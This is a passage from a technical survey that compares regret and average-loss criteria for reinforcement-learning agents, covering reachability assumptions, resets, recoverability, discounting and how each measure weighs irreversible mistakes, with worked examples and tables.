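Not knowing which states are reachable adds to an agent's regret even when the reachability assumption holds. Fruit and colleagues prove this with a family of small environments. In state x, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 per step. A risky action gives no reward and leads with an unknown probability ε to a state y, which gives a reward of 1 per step. If ε is zero, the safe action is best and each risky try loses 1/2 in reward. If ε is tiny but positive, the agent should keep trying the risky action until it reaches y.

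A long series of failures can't prove that ε is zero. An agent that tries the risky action about √T times will probably discover y within roughly 10,000 steps if ε is 0.01, but it loses about 500 units of reward over a million steps if y is unreachable. An agent that tries it only about log T times loses just 7 units if y is unreachable, but if ε is 0.01 it needs around 100 tries to discover y, which take about e^100 steps, or more than 10^43. The theorem shows that this trade-off is general, since no algorithm can have logarithmic regret when y is unreachable and also learn in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε whenever y is reachable. An agent that knows a limit on the span in advance can avoid the trade-off, because a very small ε would imply a span above the limit.

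### Resets

Resets make a starting state reachable even when the agent's own actions can't take it back there. Osband and Van Roy show how to fit episodic learning into the general framework by adding the time within the episode to the state and having the environment move the agent back to a starting state every H steps. The agent then loses at most H rewards from a mistake, even if the environment has traps. If a reset puts the agent back in front of the two doors every 100 steps, it loses 100 rewards the first time it picks the wrong door, and then it knows to pick the other. If it makes its first choice by coin flip, its total expected regret is 50, regardless of T.

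Fruit and colleagues point out that environments with resets satisfy TUCRL's starting-state assumption. They give this as a reason the assumption is common in practice, but that reason applies only where someone performs the resets.

### Recoverability in general environments

The diameter and the span presuppose a finite set of states that the agent can observe. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, need a condition for environments where the next observation may depend on the entire history. They use recoverability. Rescale optimal values to lie between 0 and 1, and let h_t be the history at time t. An environment is recoverable if

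max over π of | E[V*(h_t) under the optimal policy] - E[V*(h_t) under π] | → 0 as t grows

Strictly, the maximum is a supremum. In the long run, even an agent that has acted as badly as possible must be able to recover nearly all the value by switching to optimal behaviour. The modified two-door example does not meet this condition at γ = 0.95 because the effective horizon stays fixed. If the effective horizon grows without limit, every finite weakly communicating environment is recoverable, even if the agent only partially observes its state.

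Leike and colleagues prove that regret is sublinear if the environment is recoverable, the effective horizon grows more slowly than time, and the agent's expected shortfall from its current situation goes to zero. The shortfall condition concerns only how well the agent does from wherever it has ended up, and recoverability turns good performance from there into low regret from the start. Their learning agent, which samples an environment from its current beliefs and follows that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, meets the shortfall condition in any countable class of environments. The theorem gives no rate, so we can't use it to calculate how large the regret is after a particular number of steps.

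A discounting agent can have linear regret in an unrecoverable environment even if it knows everything. Suppose one door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step for ten steps and 0 afterwards, and the other leads to a room that gives 0 for ten steps and 1 per step afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the first room has a discounted value of 6.5 and the second 3.5, so the agent chooses the first. Over T steps it collects a total reward of 10, while the other room would have given T - 10, because the agent optimises for about ten steps ahead and regret counts all T.

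### Which conditions are sufficient and which are necessary

All of these conditions are sufficient for some guarantee, but none is necessary:

| Condition | Guarantee | Harmless case it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating | Regret of order DS√(AT) with UCRL2 | An entrance hall with no way back |
| Weakly communicating | Regret of order span · S√(AT) with REGAL, given a limit on the span | Isolated states that the agent can never enter |
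| Every state reachable from the start leads back to it | Regret of order √T with TUCRL | A start in an entrance hall |
| Reset every H steps | A mistake costs at most H | An ordinary communicating environment without resets |
| Recoverable, with a suitable discount function | Sublinear regret, without a rate | Two doors with a reliable sign on the good one |

The span results show that a finite diameter isn't necessary for interesting regret bounds, although it was reasonable in 2008 for Auer and colleagues to write that it "seems necessary for interesting bounds". The two-door proof shows only that the class must not contain pairs of environments in which the agent risks a permanent loss that it can't foresee. A reachability assumption rules out permanent losses, and a sign or the mentor studied by Plaut and colleagues lets the agent foresee them.

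Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, attribute the difficulty in the two-door example to the agent visiting the decisive state only once. Learning becomes possible if some policy can visit the relevant states repeatedly. They treat weak communication as sufficient for this but don't claim it is necessary.

### What current theory assumes

Recent work on average reward still relies on these assumptions. In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) study how to identify optimal policies. They consider only communicating environments, on the grounds that a learning agent has to explore everywhere and shouldn't be penalised for getting trapped. This is a sensible way to isolate the statistical problem, but it also lets their algorithm collect data by choosing actions uniformly at random. If a fatal action were always available, such an agent would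 soon take it.

Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, state that sublinear regret without resets requires some additional structural assumption, and theirs is weak communication. Within that class the theory has improved a great deal. The best regret bounds are now of order √(span · SAT), which matches the lower bound up to logarithms. What separates algorithms is how long they take to reach this rate. Take a span of 100, S = 10 and A = 2, and ignore constants and logarithms again:

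- An earlier algorithm that is practical to compute and needs no knowledge of the span, PMEVI-DT, has a guarantee at the optimal rate only after span^10 · S^40 · A^20 steps, or about 10^66.
- The new algorithm, FOCUS, needs span² · S³ · A steps, or 20 million, if it doesn't know the span.
- If it does know the span, FOCUS needs span · S³ · A steps, or 200,000.

After 20 million steps, the new bound allows a regret of about 0.01 per step, while the UCRL2 bound with D = 100 allows 0.32. Zamir and colleagues also prove that if the algorithm doesn't know the span, the part of the bound that covers the early phase must grow with the square of the span.

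The proof needs weak communication only in its second step. The first step bounds the difference between the agent's rewards and the discounted optimal value of each state the agent itself visits, rescaled to a reward per step. This bound needs no reachability assumption. The second step converts it to a regret bound by adding at most (1-γ)T times the largest difference in discounted optimal value between any two states. In a weakly communicating environment, this difference is at most twice the span, so with γ = 1 - 1/T the conversion adds at most twice the span, however long the run. In the two-door example, the difference is T, so the added term is also T.

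Wang and Si also use weak communication to turn high-probability bounds into bounds on expected regret. They restart an algorithm in stretches of doubling length, discarding all earlier data each time. Each restart begins wherever the agent is. This works because weak communication makes the best long-run average the same from every state, so a bad position at the end of one stretch doesn't lower what the agent can achieve in the next.

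Wang and Si call learning algorithms for multichain environments underexplored, and justifiably so given the impossibility result. The existing positive results change what the agent can do or what it has to achieve. Zurek and Chen give the learner a simulator that returns a sample of the next state for any state and action it chooses, so it can try both doors without going through either. To find a policy whose long-run average is within ε of the best from every state, the learner needs about SA(B + span)/ε² samples, where B is the longest expected time that any policy spends in states it will eventually leave for good. They prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithms. With S = 10, A = 2, B + span = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 200,000 samples, again without constants and logarithms. The learner loses no reward while sampling, so the guarantee is about its final policy and not about regret.

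Yu and Heidt's algorithms need the transition graph, which lists the states each action can lead to without giving probabilities, but in principle they don't need a simulator. The graph lets one divide the environment into regions where the agent can move freely and states it will only pass through. The basic algorithm learns the best long-run average within each region, then whether to stay in a region or leave it for a better one. Yu and Heidt prove that it finds an optimal policy in finite time, but they don't bound its regret. They note that the data may have to come from several runs, because a single run may not pass through all the relevant regions.

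With the graph, the agent knows which choices are final before it makes them, so it can explore safely inside a region and put off leaving. This would help an agent that can gather useful evidence before it commits. It doesn't help at the two doors, where the agent already knows its choice is final but doesn't know which room gives the reward.

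## Average loss: comparison from every state the agent visits

At every step, average loss compares the agent with an optimal policy that starts from the agent's current state, rather than from the state where the run began. The loss at that step is how much more reward this policy would collect from then on than the agent does.

### The original definition

Strehl and Littman (2005), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*, introduced average loss because they wanted a measure based on the rewards an agent actually receives while it learns. For a run of T steps, they define the instantaneous loss at step t as

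loss(t) = V*(s_t) - (r_t + γ r_(t+1) + ... + γ^(T-1-t) r_(T-1))

where V*(s_t), without a subscript, is the optimal discounted value over an endless run. The average loss is then

(1/T) · [ loss(0) + loss(1) + ... + loss(T-1) ]

In their 2008 journal article, Strehl and Littman illustrate the definition with a table that has one row for each step of the run, from 1 to T. The table below does the same with numerical values.

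An open doorway connects two rooms. The good room gives a reward of 1 per step, including the step on which the agent leaves, and the bad room gives 0. With γ = 0.5, the optimal value is 2 in the good room and 1 in the bad room, because walking back takes one step that earns no reward. The agent starts in the good room, goes into the bad room to explore, stays one step longer than necessary and then returns.

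| t | Room | Move | Reward | V*(s_t) | Discounted rewards from t to the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Good | Leaves | 1 | 2 | 1.1875 | 0.8125 |
| 1 | Bad | Stays | 0 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 2 | Bad | Returns | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Good | Stays | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Good | Stays | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The losses add up to 3.1875, so the average loss is about 0.64.

The agent makes no mistakes from t = 2 onwards, yet its loss rises to 1 by the last step, because V* includes rewards forever while the agent's own rewards stop counting when the run ends. Strehl and Littman therefore ask for a run much longer than the effective horizon. For example, a flawless agent that collects reward 1 at every step has a loss of γ^n/(1-γ) with n steps left. Over a whole run these losses add up to at most γ/(1-γ)², which is 380 at γ = 0.95. On a scale from 0 to 20, the agent's average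 loss is about 3.8 for a run of 100 steps, 0.38 for 1,000 and 0.038 for 10,000.

For their proofs, Strehl and Littman also define an adjusted average loss, which removes this effect by using a window of the same length, m, for every step. The agent gets credit for the m rewards it actually receives from step t, plus γ^m V*(s_(t+m)), as if it acted optimally after that. The average covers only steps with a full window. In the five-step run with m = 2, the adjusted losses at the first four steps are 0.75, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the agent loses something only at the two steps where it chose badly.

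### Expected rewards over the remaining steps

Kawaguchi solves the same problem differently, by giving the optimal policy only as many steps as the agent has left. This version also replaces the rewards received with expected rewards:

(1/T) Σ_(t=0..T-1) [ V*_(T-t)(s_t) - V^A_(T-t)(h_t) ]

Kawaguchi's original definition sums from t = 0 to T, which gives T+1 terms, but divides by T. The result equals the formula above for a run of T+1 steps, multiplied by (T+1)/T. The original also attaches the time t to the agent's policy, which could mean that the agent's knowledge is frozen at that time. Here, as before, V^A includes later learning.

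The two-room example is deterministic, so the agent's expected rewards are the rewards it received. The optimal values for the remaining steps are 1.9375, 0.875, 0.75, 1.5 and 1. The losses are therefore 0.75, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25 instead of 0.64.

| | Strehl and Littman | Kawaguchi |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's side | Rewards received in this run | Expected rewards, given the history |
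| Horizon of the optimal policy | Endless | The steps left in the run |
| Discounting | Requires γ below 1 | Also works with γ = 1 |
| Loss at a single step | Can be negative | Never negative |

A loss can be negative when the agent is lucky. Suppose the only available action is to pull a slot machine that pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.95. The optimal value is always 10. If the agent wins ten times in a row and then half the time, its discounted rewards from the start of the streak total about 14, so its loss there is about -4. If the loss is computed from expected rewards instead, it is always zero because the agent has only one action.

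If one also averages over all possible runs, the effects of luck cancel out. The expected discounted reward from step t to the end, given the history, is V^A_(T-t)(h_t), so the two definitions differ only in their horizon. An infinite horizon adds at most γ^n/(1-γ) to the optimal value when n steps are left, which raises the average loss by between 0 and γ/(T(1-γ)²). At γ = 0.95 and T = 10,000, the two definitions differ by at most 0.038 in expectation. A theorem about expected loss under one definition therefore holds almost unchanged under the other, provided γ is fixed.

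### What changes with the comparator

Suppose that at step t the agent is in s_t and the optimal policy that started at s_0 is in s*_t. There are T-t steps left. From here on, the agent falls behind by

- V*_(T-t)(s*_t) - V^A_(T-t)(h_t) under regret
- V*_(T-t)(s_t) - V^A_(T-t)(h_t) under average loss

The agent's value is the same in both lines, so the lines differ by V*_(T-t)(s*_t) - V*_(T-t)(s_t), which is how much more the optimal policy's state is worth than the agent's. In the five-step run, at t = 1, the comparator for regret is in the good room with a value of 1.875, while the comparator for average loss starts in the bad room with a value of 0.875. The agent's value is 0.375, so the shortfall is 1.5 under regret and 0.5 under average loss.

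Reachability assumptions limit this difference in position. In a communicating environment with γ = 1, for example, it is at most the diameter D. In the two-door example, an agent in the bad room is T − t behind. Average loss does not include this difference because it compares two values from the same state. Kawaguchi can therefore say that average loss needs no assumption about which states are reachable.

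After each restart, the optimal policy chooses its own actions. The comparator that starts in the bad room at t = 1 goes back to the good room at once, whereas the agent waits a step. A new comparator starts from the agent's current state at every step, so a run of T steps has T comparators. The comparator at t = 0 starts in the same state and runs for the same number of steps as the comparator for regret, so the first loss in Kawaguchi's sum is the T-step regret, which is 0.75 in the example. The other losses are the regrets of shorter runs that begin further along the agent's path.

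For the shopkeeper who lost the regular customers in the first month, regret on day 100 still compares the shop with one that kept them. Average loss compares the shopkeeper with an optimal policy that starts on day 100 with the same shop, without the regulars. If a price cut would win them back, the optimal policy makes the cut, and a shopkeeper who doesn't has a loss that day. If nothing would win them back, a shopkeeper who orders perfectly for the remaining customers has a loss of zero.

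In 2008, Auer and colleagues described Strehl and Littman's measure as a comparison along the learner's own path, and said that they were interested in the rewards of the optimal policy along the path that policy would take. Their reason is that Strehl and Littman consider only discounted rewards, which "seems to be less natural when dealing with regret". This is an objection to discounting rather than to the comparator, since average loss over the remaining steps also works with γ = 1. A better argument for their choice is that regret includes the reward lost in every step the agent needs to get out of a bad part of the environment.

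In a footnote, they add that the comparison in Strehl and Littman uses state values, not rewards. At t = 1 in the example, the agent gets no reward for staying in the bad room, and an optimal policy would also get none on that step because it would be walking back. Comparing immediate rewards would therefore give no loss, but comparing values gives a loss of 0.5 because waiting a step delays all later rewards.

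### Why averaging the rewards alone would not work

A simpler measure would leave out the optimal policy and average the agent's discounted return over the states it visits. Kearns and Singh considered this, according to Strehl and Littman, and objected that the discount factor would then play no role. The argument is short:

1. The reward r_k counts fully in the return from step k. It counts with weight γ in the return from step k-1, with weight γ² in the return from step k-2, and so on back to step 0.
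2. Its total weight is 1 + γ + ... + γ^k = (1-γ^(k+1))/(1-γ). After a few effective horizons this is almost exactly 1/(1-γ), whatever k is.
3. In a long run, the average return is therefore close to the average reward per step divided by 1-γ.

Changing γ multiplies every agent's score by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. If a designer set γ = 0.95 to express a preference for early rewards, that choice would have no effect on the ranking.

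Strehl and Littman reply that discounting does matter if one averages the loss instead. The agent's rewards still collapse to an average in the same way, but the optimal values don't. An optimal policy's rewards from s_t are ones that the agent may never receive, so they don't reappear in the returns from later steps. In a long run this leaves

average loss ≈ mean of V*(s_t) over the visited states - (average reward)/(1-γ)

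and γ affects which policy is optimal and how much it can collect.

In the rescaled version of Liu and Su's environment used earlier, for example, a poor region gives a reward of 0.5 per step, a rich region gives 1, and 1,000 steps without reward lie between them. An agent that stays in the poor region forever has an average reward of 0.5 for any γ. At γ = 0.95, rewards 1,000 steps away are worth practically nothing, so staying is optimal and the loss is zero. At γ = 0.9999, crossing is worth about 9,050 and staying only 5,000, so the agent's loss is about 4,050 at every step. Crossing becomes optimal above γ ≈ 0.9993, where 1,000 steps of discounting halve the value of the rich region.

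The reply is correct, but discounting affects only the optimal values. If two agents visit the same states equally often over a long run, average loss still ranks them by average reward, as the simpler measure does. An agent's score also depends on which states it visits, because the optimal values of those states enter the mean.

### Counting bad steps

Average loss has an older relative that counts steps instead of averaging shortfalls. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, defines the sample complexity of exploration as the number of steps t at which

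V^A(h_t) < V*(s_t) - ε

where both values are discounted and cover an endless run. The idea is to count the steps on which the agent is exploring instead of exploiting what it knows. Kakade calls the definition somewhat self-referential, because the algorithm produces the path on which it is then judged. A low count doesn't mean that the agent could act well everywhere, only in the states it "happens to visit".

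Kakade also gives a version without discounting, which divides the run into cycles of H steps, adds up the expected rewards until the current cycle ends, and divides by H. The horizon shrinks during each cycle, much as it does over the whole run in Kawaguchi's average loss, and then resets to H. With H = 100, an agent with five steps left in its cycle can be at most 0.05 below optimal. If ε is 0.05, the last five steps of every cycle never count, however badly the agent behaves.

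The count uses the same comparator as average loss, and for discounted rewards it uses the same shortfalls as the expected version with an infinite horizon, but it doesn't measure their size. Suppose one agent is 10 below optimal on 2% of its steps and optimal on the rest, while another is 0.2 below optimal on every step. Both have an average loss of 0.2. The count includes 2% of the first agent's steps whether ε is 0.5 or 0.1, but it includes none of the second agent's steps when ε is 0.5 and all of them when ε is 0.1.

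The count also has no time limit. Strehl and Littman explain that an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of the environment, and will make mistakes when it gets there. A bound can therefore limit the number of bad steps but not when they occur. It also doesn't require the agent to know when it has finished learning. However, Liu and Su point out that the count doesn't directly measure performance over the first T steps. A learner could act optimally for exactly T steps and still have a very large count because of later mistakes.

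A different objection led Strehl and Littman to average loss. The sample complexity of exploration is based on the expected value of an agent's future behaviour, but the user gets the rewards the agent actually collects.

### "Regret" along the agent's own path

In work on discounted problems, "regret" often means a sum along the path the agent takes. For example, Liu and Su define γ-regret as

Σ_(t=0..T-1) [ (1-γ) V*(s_t) - r_t ]

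Multiplying the optimal value from the agent's current state by 1-γ converts it into a reward per step. Each term in the average loss is this amount minus the reward the agent receives at that step. A single term is not a loss in the earlier sense, and it can be negative even without luck. For example, if a state gives a reward of 1 once and leads to a room that gives none, its optimal value is 1. At γ = 0.95, the term for that state is 0.05 - 1 = -0.95.

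Over a long run such differences balance out. Let Δ_t be V*(s_t) minus the discounted rewards the agent receives from step t onwards in a run that never ends. This is Strehl and Littman's instantaneous loss without the cutoff at T. Liu and Su show that γ-regret differs from (1-γ)(Δ_0 + ... + Δ_(T-1)) by at most 1/(1-γ). The two are close because each reward appears in many of the Δ_t, with weights that add up to nearly 1/(1-γ), which is also the reason behind Kearns and Singh's objection. At γ = 0.95 and T = 10,000, γ-regret per step is therefore within 0.002 of 0.05 times the average Δ_t.

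As γ approaches 1, γ-regret approaches the sum of ρ*(s_t) - r_t, where ρ*(s_t) is the best long-run average reward from the agent's state at time t. Liu and Su call this average-reward regret. In a weakly communicating environment, ρ* is the same in every state, so the sum equals the undiscounted regret defined by Auer and colleagues. The two differ in the two-door example. An agent that opens the wrong door has a term of 1 at t = 0 and 0 at every later step, for a total of 1. If the benchmark stays at the starting state, as Osband and Van Roy require, the total is T. The formulas differ only in whether the benchmark uses s_t or s_0, so checking this subscript helps show whether a "regret bound" accounts for irreversible mistakes.

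He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, use expected values on both sides:

Regret(T) = Σ_(t=0..T-1) [ V*(s_t) - V^A(h_t) ]

Both values cover an endless run, so the end of the run does not affect them. This sum is exactly T times the expected version of average loss with an endless horizon, so dividing any upper bound on the sum by T gives an upper bound on that average loss. The sum is larger than Liu and Su's measure by a factor of about 1/(1-γ). At γ = 0.95, a total of 2,000 in the units of He and colleagues is about 100 in those of Liu and Su, so comparing two theorems without converting the units can be wrong by a factor of 20.

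The five-step run shows how much the scales differ. Suppose the agent stays in the good room forever after the fifth step, with γ still 0.5.

| Measure | Value for the five-step run | Largest possible value when γ is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted T-step regret | 0.75 | (1-γ^T)/(1-γ) |
| Average loss, Strehl and Littman | 0.64 | 1/(1-γ) |
| Average loss, Kawaguchi | 0.25 | Below 1/(1-γ) |
| Number of steps more than 0.6 below optimal, Kakade | 1 | No limit |
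| γ-regret, Liu and Su | 1 | T |
| Regret along the path, He and colleagues | 1.25 | T/(1-γ) |

### Average loss in the limit

For environments where the next observation can depend on the whole history, researchers often ask only what happens in the long run. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call an agent weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class,

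(1/n) Σ_(t=1..n) [ V*(h_t) - V^A(h_t) ] → 0 as n grows

Lattimore and Hutter divide values by the total weight of all future rewards, so values lie between 0 and 1. For a fixed γ, this means multiplying by 1-γ. The condition is then that the expected average loss, with an infinite horizon, goes to zero. They also allow discount functions whose effective horizon grows with time, and the rescaling keeps early and late values comparable.

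Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall itself, rather than its average, to go to zero. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent can achieve this in all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable, and their proof shows why averaging helps. In one environment, the action "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. A second environment is identical until some late time, after which a long enough series of "down" actions makes every further "down" give a reward of 1. At γ = 0.95, the series takes six steps.

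If an agent keeps testing for this reward, its value at the start of each test is at most 0.37 in the environment with nothing to unlock. The optimal value there is 0.5, so the agent's shortfall keeps returning to 0.13 or more. If the agent stops testing, it may be in the environment with the hidden reward, where it will get at most 0.5 per step forever while the optimal value is at least 0.75. The shortfall therefore can't go to zero in both environments.

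The average loss can approach zero because the agent may test more and more rarely. Suppose it tests for six steps at t = 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on. By step one million, it has made 17 tests and lost 51 units of reward in the environment with nothing to unlock. Each lost reward increases the sum of rescaled shortfalls by at most its own size, so the average is at most about 0.00005. In the environment with the hidden reward, the agent finds it at the next test and can keep choosing "down".

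Leike and colleagues call this convergence in Cesàro average, meaning that the running mean converges even if the individual terms don't. Their own theorem on recoverable environments uses the stronger condition that the expected shortfall at time t goes to zero. This implies that the expected average also goes to zero, but the tests above show that the converse can fail.

Neither condition sets a deadline for performing well. An agent satisfies both even if it loses all available reward for its first billion steps, as long as it then acts optimally from whatever state it has reached. An average loss over T steps would show this early loss for any T that someone is likely to care about.

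## How averaging limits the cost of an irreversible mistake

Regret and average loss use different comparators, but both are weighted sums of the action gaps along the agent's own path. The sums differ only in their weights, which determine how much an irreversible mistake can add to each sum and how much its timing matters.

### Both criteria as weighted sums of action gaps

Suppose the agent is in state s_k with T-k steps left and takes action a_k. The action gap is

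g_k = V*_(T-k)(s_k) - [ r(s_k,a_k) + γ Σ P(s'|s_k,a_k) V*_(T-k-1)(s') ]

The bracketed term is the most reward the agent can still expect after taking a_k. The gap is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. If the action is irreversible, the optimal values of the next states are lower, so the gap includes all the reward the agent can no longer get.

The agent's shortfall at any step t is a discounted sum of the gaps from t onwards:

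1. Averaged over the possible next states, g_k equals V*_(T-k)(s_k) - r_k - γ V*_(T-k-1)(s_(k+1)).
2. Multiply this by γ^(k-t) and add it up for k = t, ..., T-1. The optimal value of s_(k+1) enters with a minus sign at step k and with a plus sign and the same weight at step k+1, so it cancels. Only V*_(T-t)(s_t) is left over, since the value with no steps remaining is zero.
3. The result is V*_(T-t)(s_t) minus the discounted rewards from t onwards, and the expected value of those rewards is V^A_(T-t)(h_t).

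At t = 0 this shortfall is the regret, so

Regret_T(A) = E Σ_k γ^k g_k

For average loss, take the version with expected rewards over the remaining steps, and average the shortfalls over all t. The gap g_k enters the loss at step k with weight 1, the loss at step k-1 with weight γ, and so on back to step 0. Hence

expected average loss = (1/T) E Σ_k g_k (1 + γ + ... + γ^k)

A mistake counts in the loss of every state the agent visited up to and including the one where it made the mistake. It doesn't count in the loss of later states, because there the comparator starts from the same damaged state as the agent.

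Both formulas reproduce the earlier figures for the five-step run between two rooms. With γ = 0.5, the agent has a gap of 0.5 when it leaves the good room at t = 0 and another gap of 0.5 when it stays in the bad room at t = 1. The regret is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75, and the average loss is (0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 1.5)/5 = 0.25.

The cancellation proves a lemma in Kakade's thesis, now usually called the performance-difference identity. It expresses the difference in value between any two policies as the sum of one policy's advantages over the states that the other visits. An advantage is how much the expected reward rises if the agent takes a particular action now and returns to the policy afterwards.

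Kakade mainly applies the lemma to a learned policy's advantages in the states that an optimal policy would visit. This is awkward for a learner, which may rarely see those states. The formulas above apply it the other way round. The advantages of an optimal policy are the gaps with a minus sign, and the sum runs over the states the learning agent visits. (Kakade rescales values to lie between 0 and 1, and states the lemma for ordinary policies, but the same proof covers a learning algorithm that uses its whole history.)

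The formula for regret still counts the rewards the optimal policy collects on its own path, even though that path no longer appears in it. An agent that opens the wrong door has a single gap, of size T, which includes every reward the optimal policy goes on to collect.

The same cancellation applies to the γ-regret of Liu and Su. When the gaps are computed for an endless run, expected γ-regret equals E Σ_k g_k plus γ times the difference in optimal value between the last state and the first. This extra term is at most γ/(1-γ) in size, so γ-regret is nearly the sum of the gaps.

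| Measure | Weight of the gap at step k | At k = 0, with γ = 0.9 and T = 100 | At k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | γ^k | 1 | 0.005 |
| γ-regret (approximately) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average loss | (1-γ^(k+1))/((1-γ)T) | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Discounted regret puts most weight on the earliest mistakes, while average loss puts least weight on them.

### An agent that falls

A small example, calculated from the two formulas and not taken from a published result, shows what the weights do. An agent receives a reward of 1 per step until step k, when it takes a fatal action. That action gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. An optimal policy never takes the fatal action.

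All the agent's gaps are zero except the one at step k. Before the fall it acts optimally, and afterwards all actions are equally useless. Without discounting, the gap at the fall is T-k. With discounting, it is (1-γ^(T-k))/(1-γ). For a run of T = 100 steps, the results are:

| Fall at step | Regret, γ = 1 | Average loss, γ = 1 | Regret, γ = 0.9 | Average loss, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 10.0 | 0.10 |
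| 10 | 90 | 9.9 | 3.5 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 50 | 25.5 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.0005 | 0.65 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 0.00003 | 0.10 |

In the undiscounted case, if the agent falls at once, the first loss is 100 and the other 99 are zero, so the average is 1. If it falls at step 50, its loss is 50 at each step from 0 to 50, because at each of them it was about to lose 50 rewards that an optimal policy would have kept. Those 51 losses of 50 give an average of 25.5 over the 100 steps.

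The average loss in a 100-step run is at most 50.5. An agent reaches this maximum if it never earns anything, even though it could have started earning 1 per step at any time. A single fall in the middle of the run gives an average loss of about half that.

A very late fall also causes only a small loss, because little reward is left to lose. In general, the undiscounted average loss is (k+1)(T-k)/T, which is largest when the fall happens halfway through the run.

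Regret and average loss rank early and late falls in opposite orders. An agent that falls at step 50 collects 50 more rewards than one that falls at once, and its regret is half as large, but its average loss is about 25 times higher. This makes more sense if average loss is read as a measure of how often the agent was in a good position that it was about to waste, which happens only once for an agent that falls at the first step, rather than as a measure of damage.

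With γ = 0.9, the average loss still rises and then falls, but it is nearly flat in the middle of the range, at just below 1 out of a possible 9.1. A mistake at step 40 would give practically the same average loss as one at step 60.

### What discounting adds

Averaging by itself limits the loss only from early mistakes. Without discounting, a fall at step k adds less than k+1 to the average loss, however long the run. A fall at step 10 therefore adds less than 11, which is negligible when the maximum is in the thousands. But a fall halfway through a run of T steps adds about T/4, which is about half the maximum at any run length. At T = 10,000, it adds 2,500.5 out of a possible 5,000.5. Kawaguchi claims only that averaging "mitigates the effects of irreversible mistakes in the early stages".

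Discounting is what limits the late ones. With γ below 1, two short observations give a cap on any single mistake:

1. No gap can be larger than 1/(1-γ), because no policy can have a higher value than that.
2. The weight 1 + γ + ... + γ^k is also at most 1/(1-γ).

A single mistake therefore adds at most

1/((1-γ)² T)

to the expected average loss, whenever it happens and whether or not the agent can undo it. At γ = 0.9 this is 100/T. For T = 100 it allows 1, and the fall at step 50 comes close with 0.99. For T = 10,000 it allows 0.01, and a fall midway costs almost exactly that.

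This cap again follows directly from the formula rather than from a theorem in the literature, although Strehl and Littman use the same arithmetic for another purpose. They also exchange the two sums, but they add up luck, which is the difference at each step between what the agent could expect and what it got. They bound this luck by 1/(1-γ) and its weight by another 1/(1-γ), then use the product to show that good and bad luck even out in a long run.

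The cap is easier to judge as a share of the range of possible values, which runs from 0 to 1/(1-γ). One mistake adds at most a fraction 1/((1-γ)T) of that range to the average loss. This fraction is the effective horizon divided by the length of the run. With γ = 0.95 and T = 10,000, it is 20/10,000, or 0.2%.

In a communicating environment with diameter D, m mistakes add at most m(D+1) to undiscounted regret, or m(D+1)/T per step. For average loss, rescaled to reward per step, the limit is m/((1-γ)T), with the effective horizon 1/(1-γ) replacing D+1. In both cases a single mistake can lose only a limited number of steps' worth of reward, so the total depends on how many mistakes the agent makes.

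The diameter is a property of the environment, where the agent can get back in about D steps, whereas the effective horizon is set by the choice of γ. Changing γ doesn't change the environment. An agent that falls halfway through 10,000 steps loses 5,000 rewards. With γ = 0.9, its average loss is only 0.01 out of nearly 10, because the measure effectively counts only about ten steps after the fall.

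Average loss doesn't require the agent to be able to return after a mistake, but the losses may be much smaller if it can. In a communicating environment with diameter D, the walking argument also works with discounting, so a gap is at most the smaller of D+1 and 1/(1-γ). With a diameter of 10 and an effective horizon of 1,000, the bound is 11 instead of 1,000.

### When the horizon approaches the length of the run

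Kawaguchi makes the stronger claim that average loss "obviates the need for any reachability assumptions". This holds for a fixed γ and a long run, because no single mistake can dominate the average, even in an environment full of traps.

The statement depends on the discount factor, though. Here is what a fall halfway through 10,000 steps adds to the average loss as γ rises:

| γ | Effective horizon | Added by the fall | Largest possible average loss | Share |
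|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.0 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99 | 900 | 11% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 1,550 | 3,680 | 42% |
| 1 | No limit | 2,500 | 5,000 | 50% |

Once the effective horizon is about as long as the run, the cap no longer excludes anything.

One can turn this into an impossibility proof by moving the two doors. In the original two-door example, the wrong door adds only 1 to the average loss for any T, even without discounting, because the gap is T and its weight is 1/T. Suppose instead that the agent reaches the doors after T/2 steps in a corridor, where it earns 1 per step and learns nothing about the doors. By the same coin-flip argument as for regret, it opens the wrong door with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two environments. Its expected average loss there is at least half of T/4, or T/8. For T = 100 the exact figure is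 12.75.

So without discounting, no algorithm can guarantee an average loss that grows more slowly than T in both environments. This is true even without a long corridor. A waiting room that gives a reward of 1 per step and moves the agent on to the doors at random, with probability 2/T at each step, produces an expected loss of about T/15 with only a few states. Excluding such cases again requires a reachability assumption, or something else that keeps the gaps small. In a communicating environment, each mistake adds at most D+1 to the undiscounted average loss, because its weight (k+1)/T is at most 1. For the same reason, undiscounted average loss cannot exceed undiscounted regret, so any assumption that gives low regret also gives low average loss.

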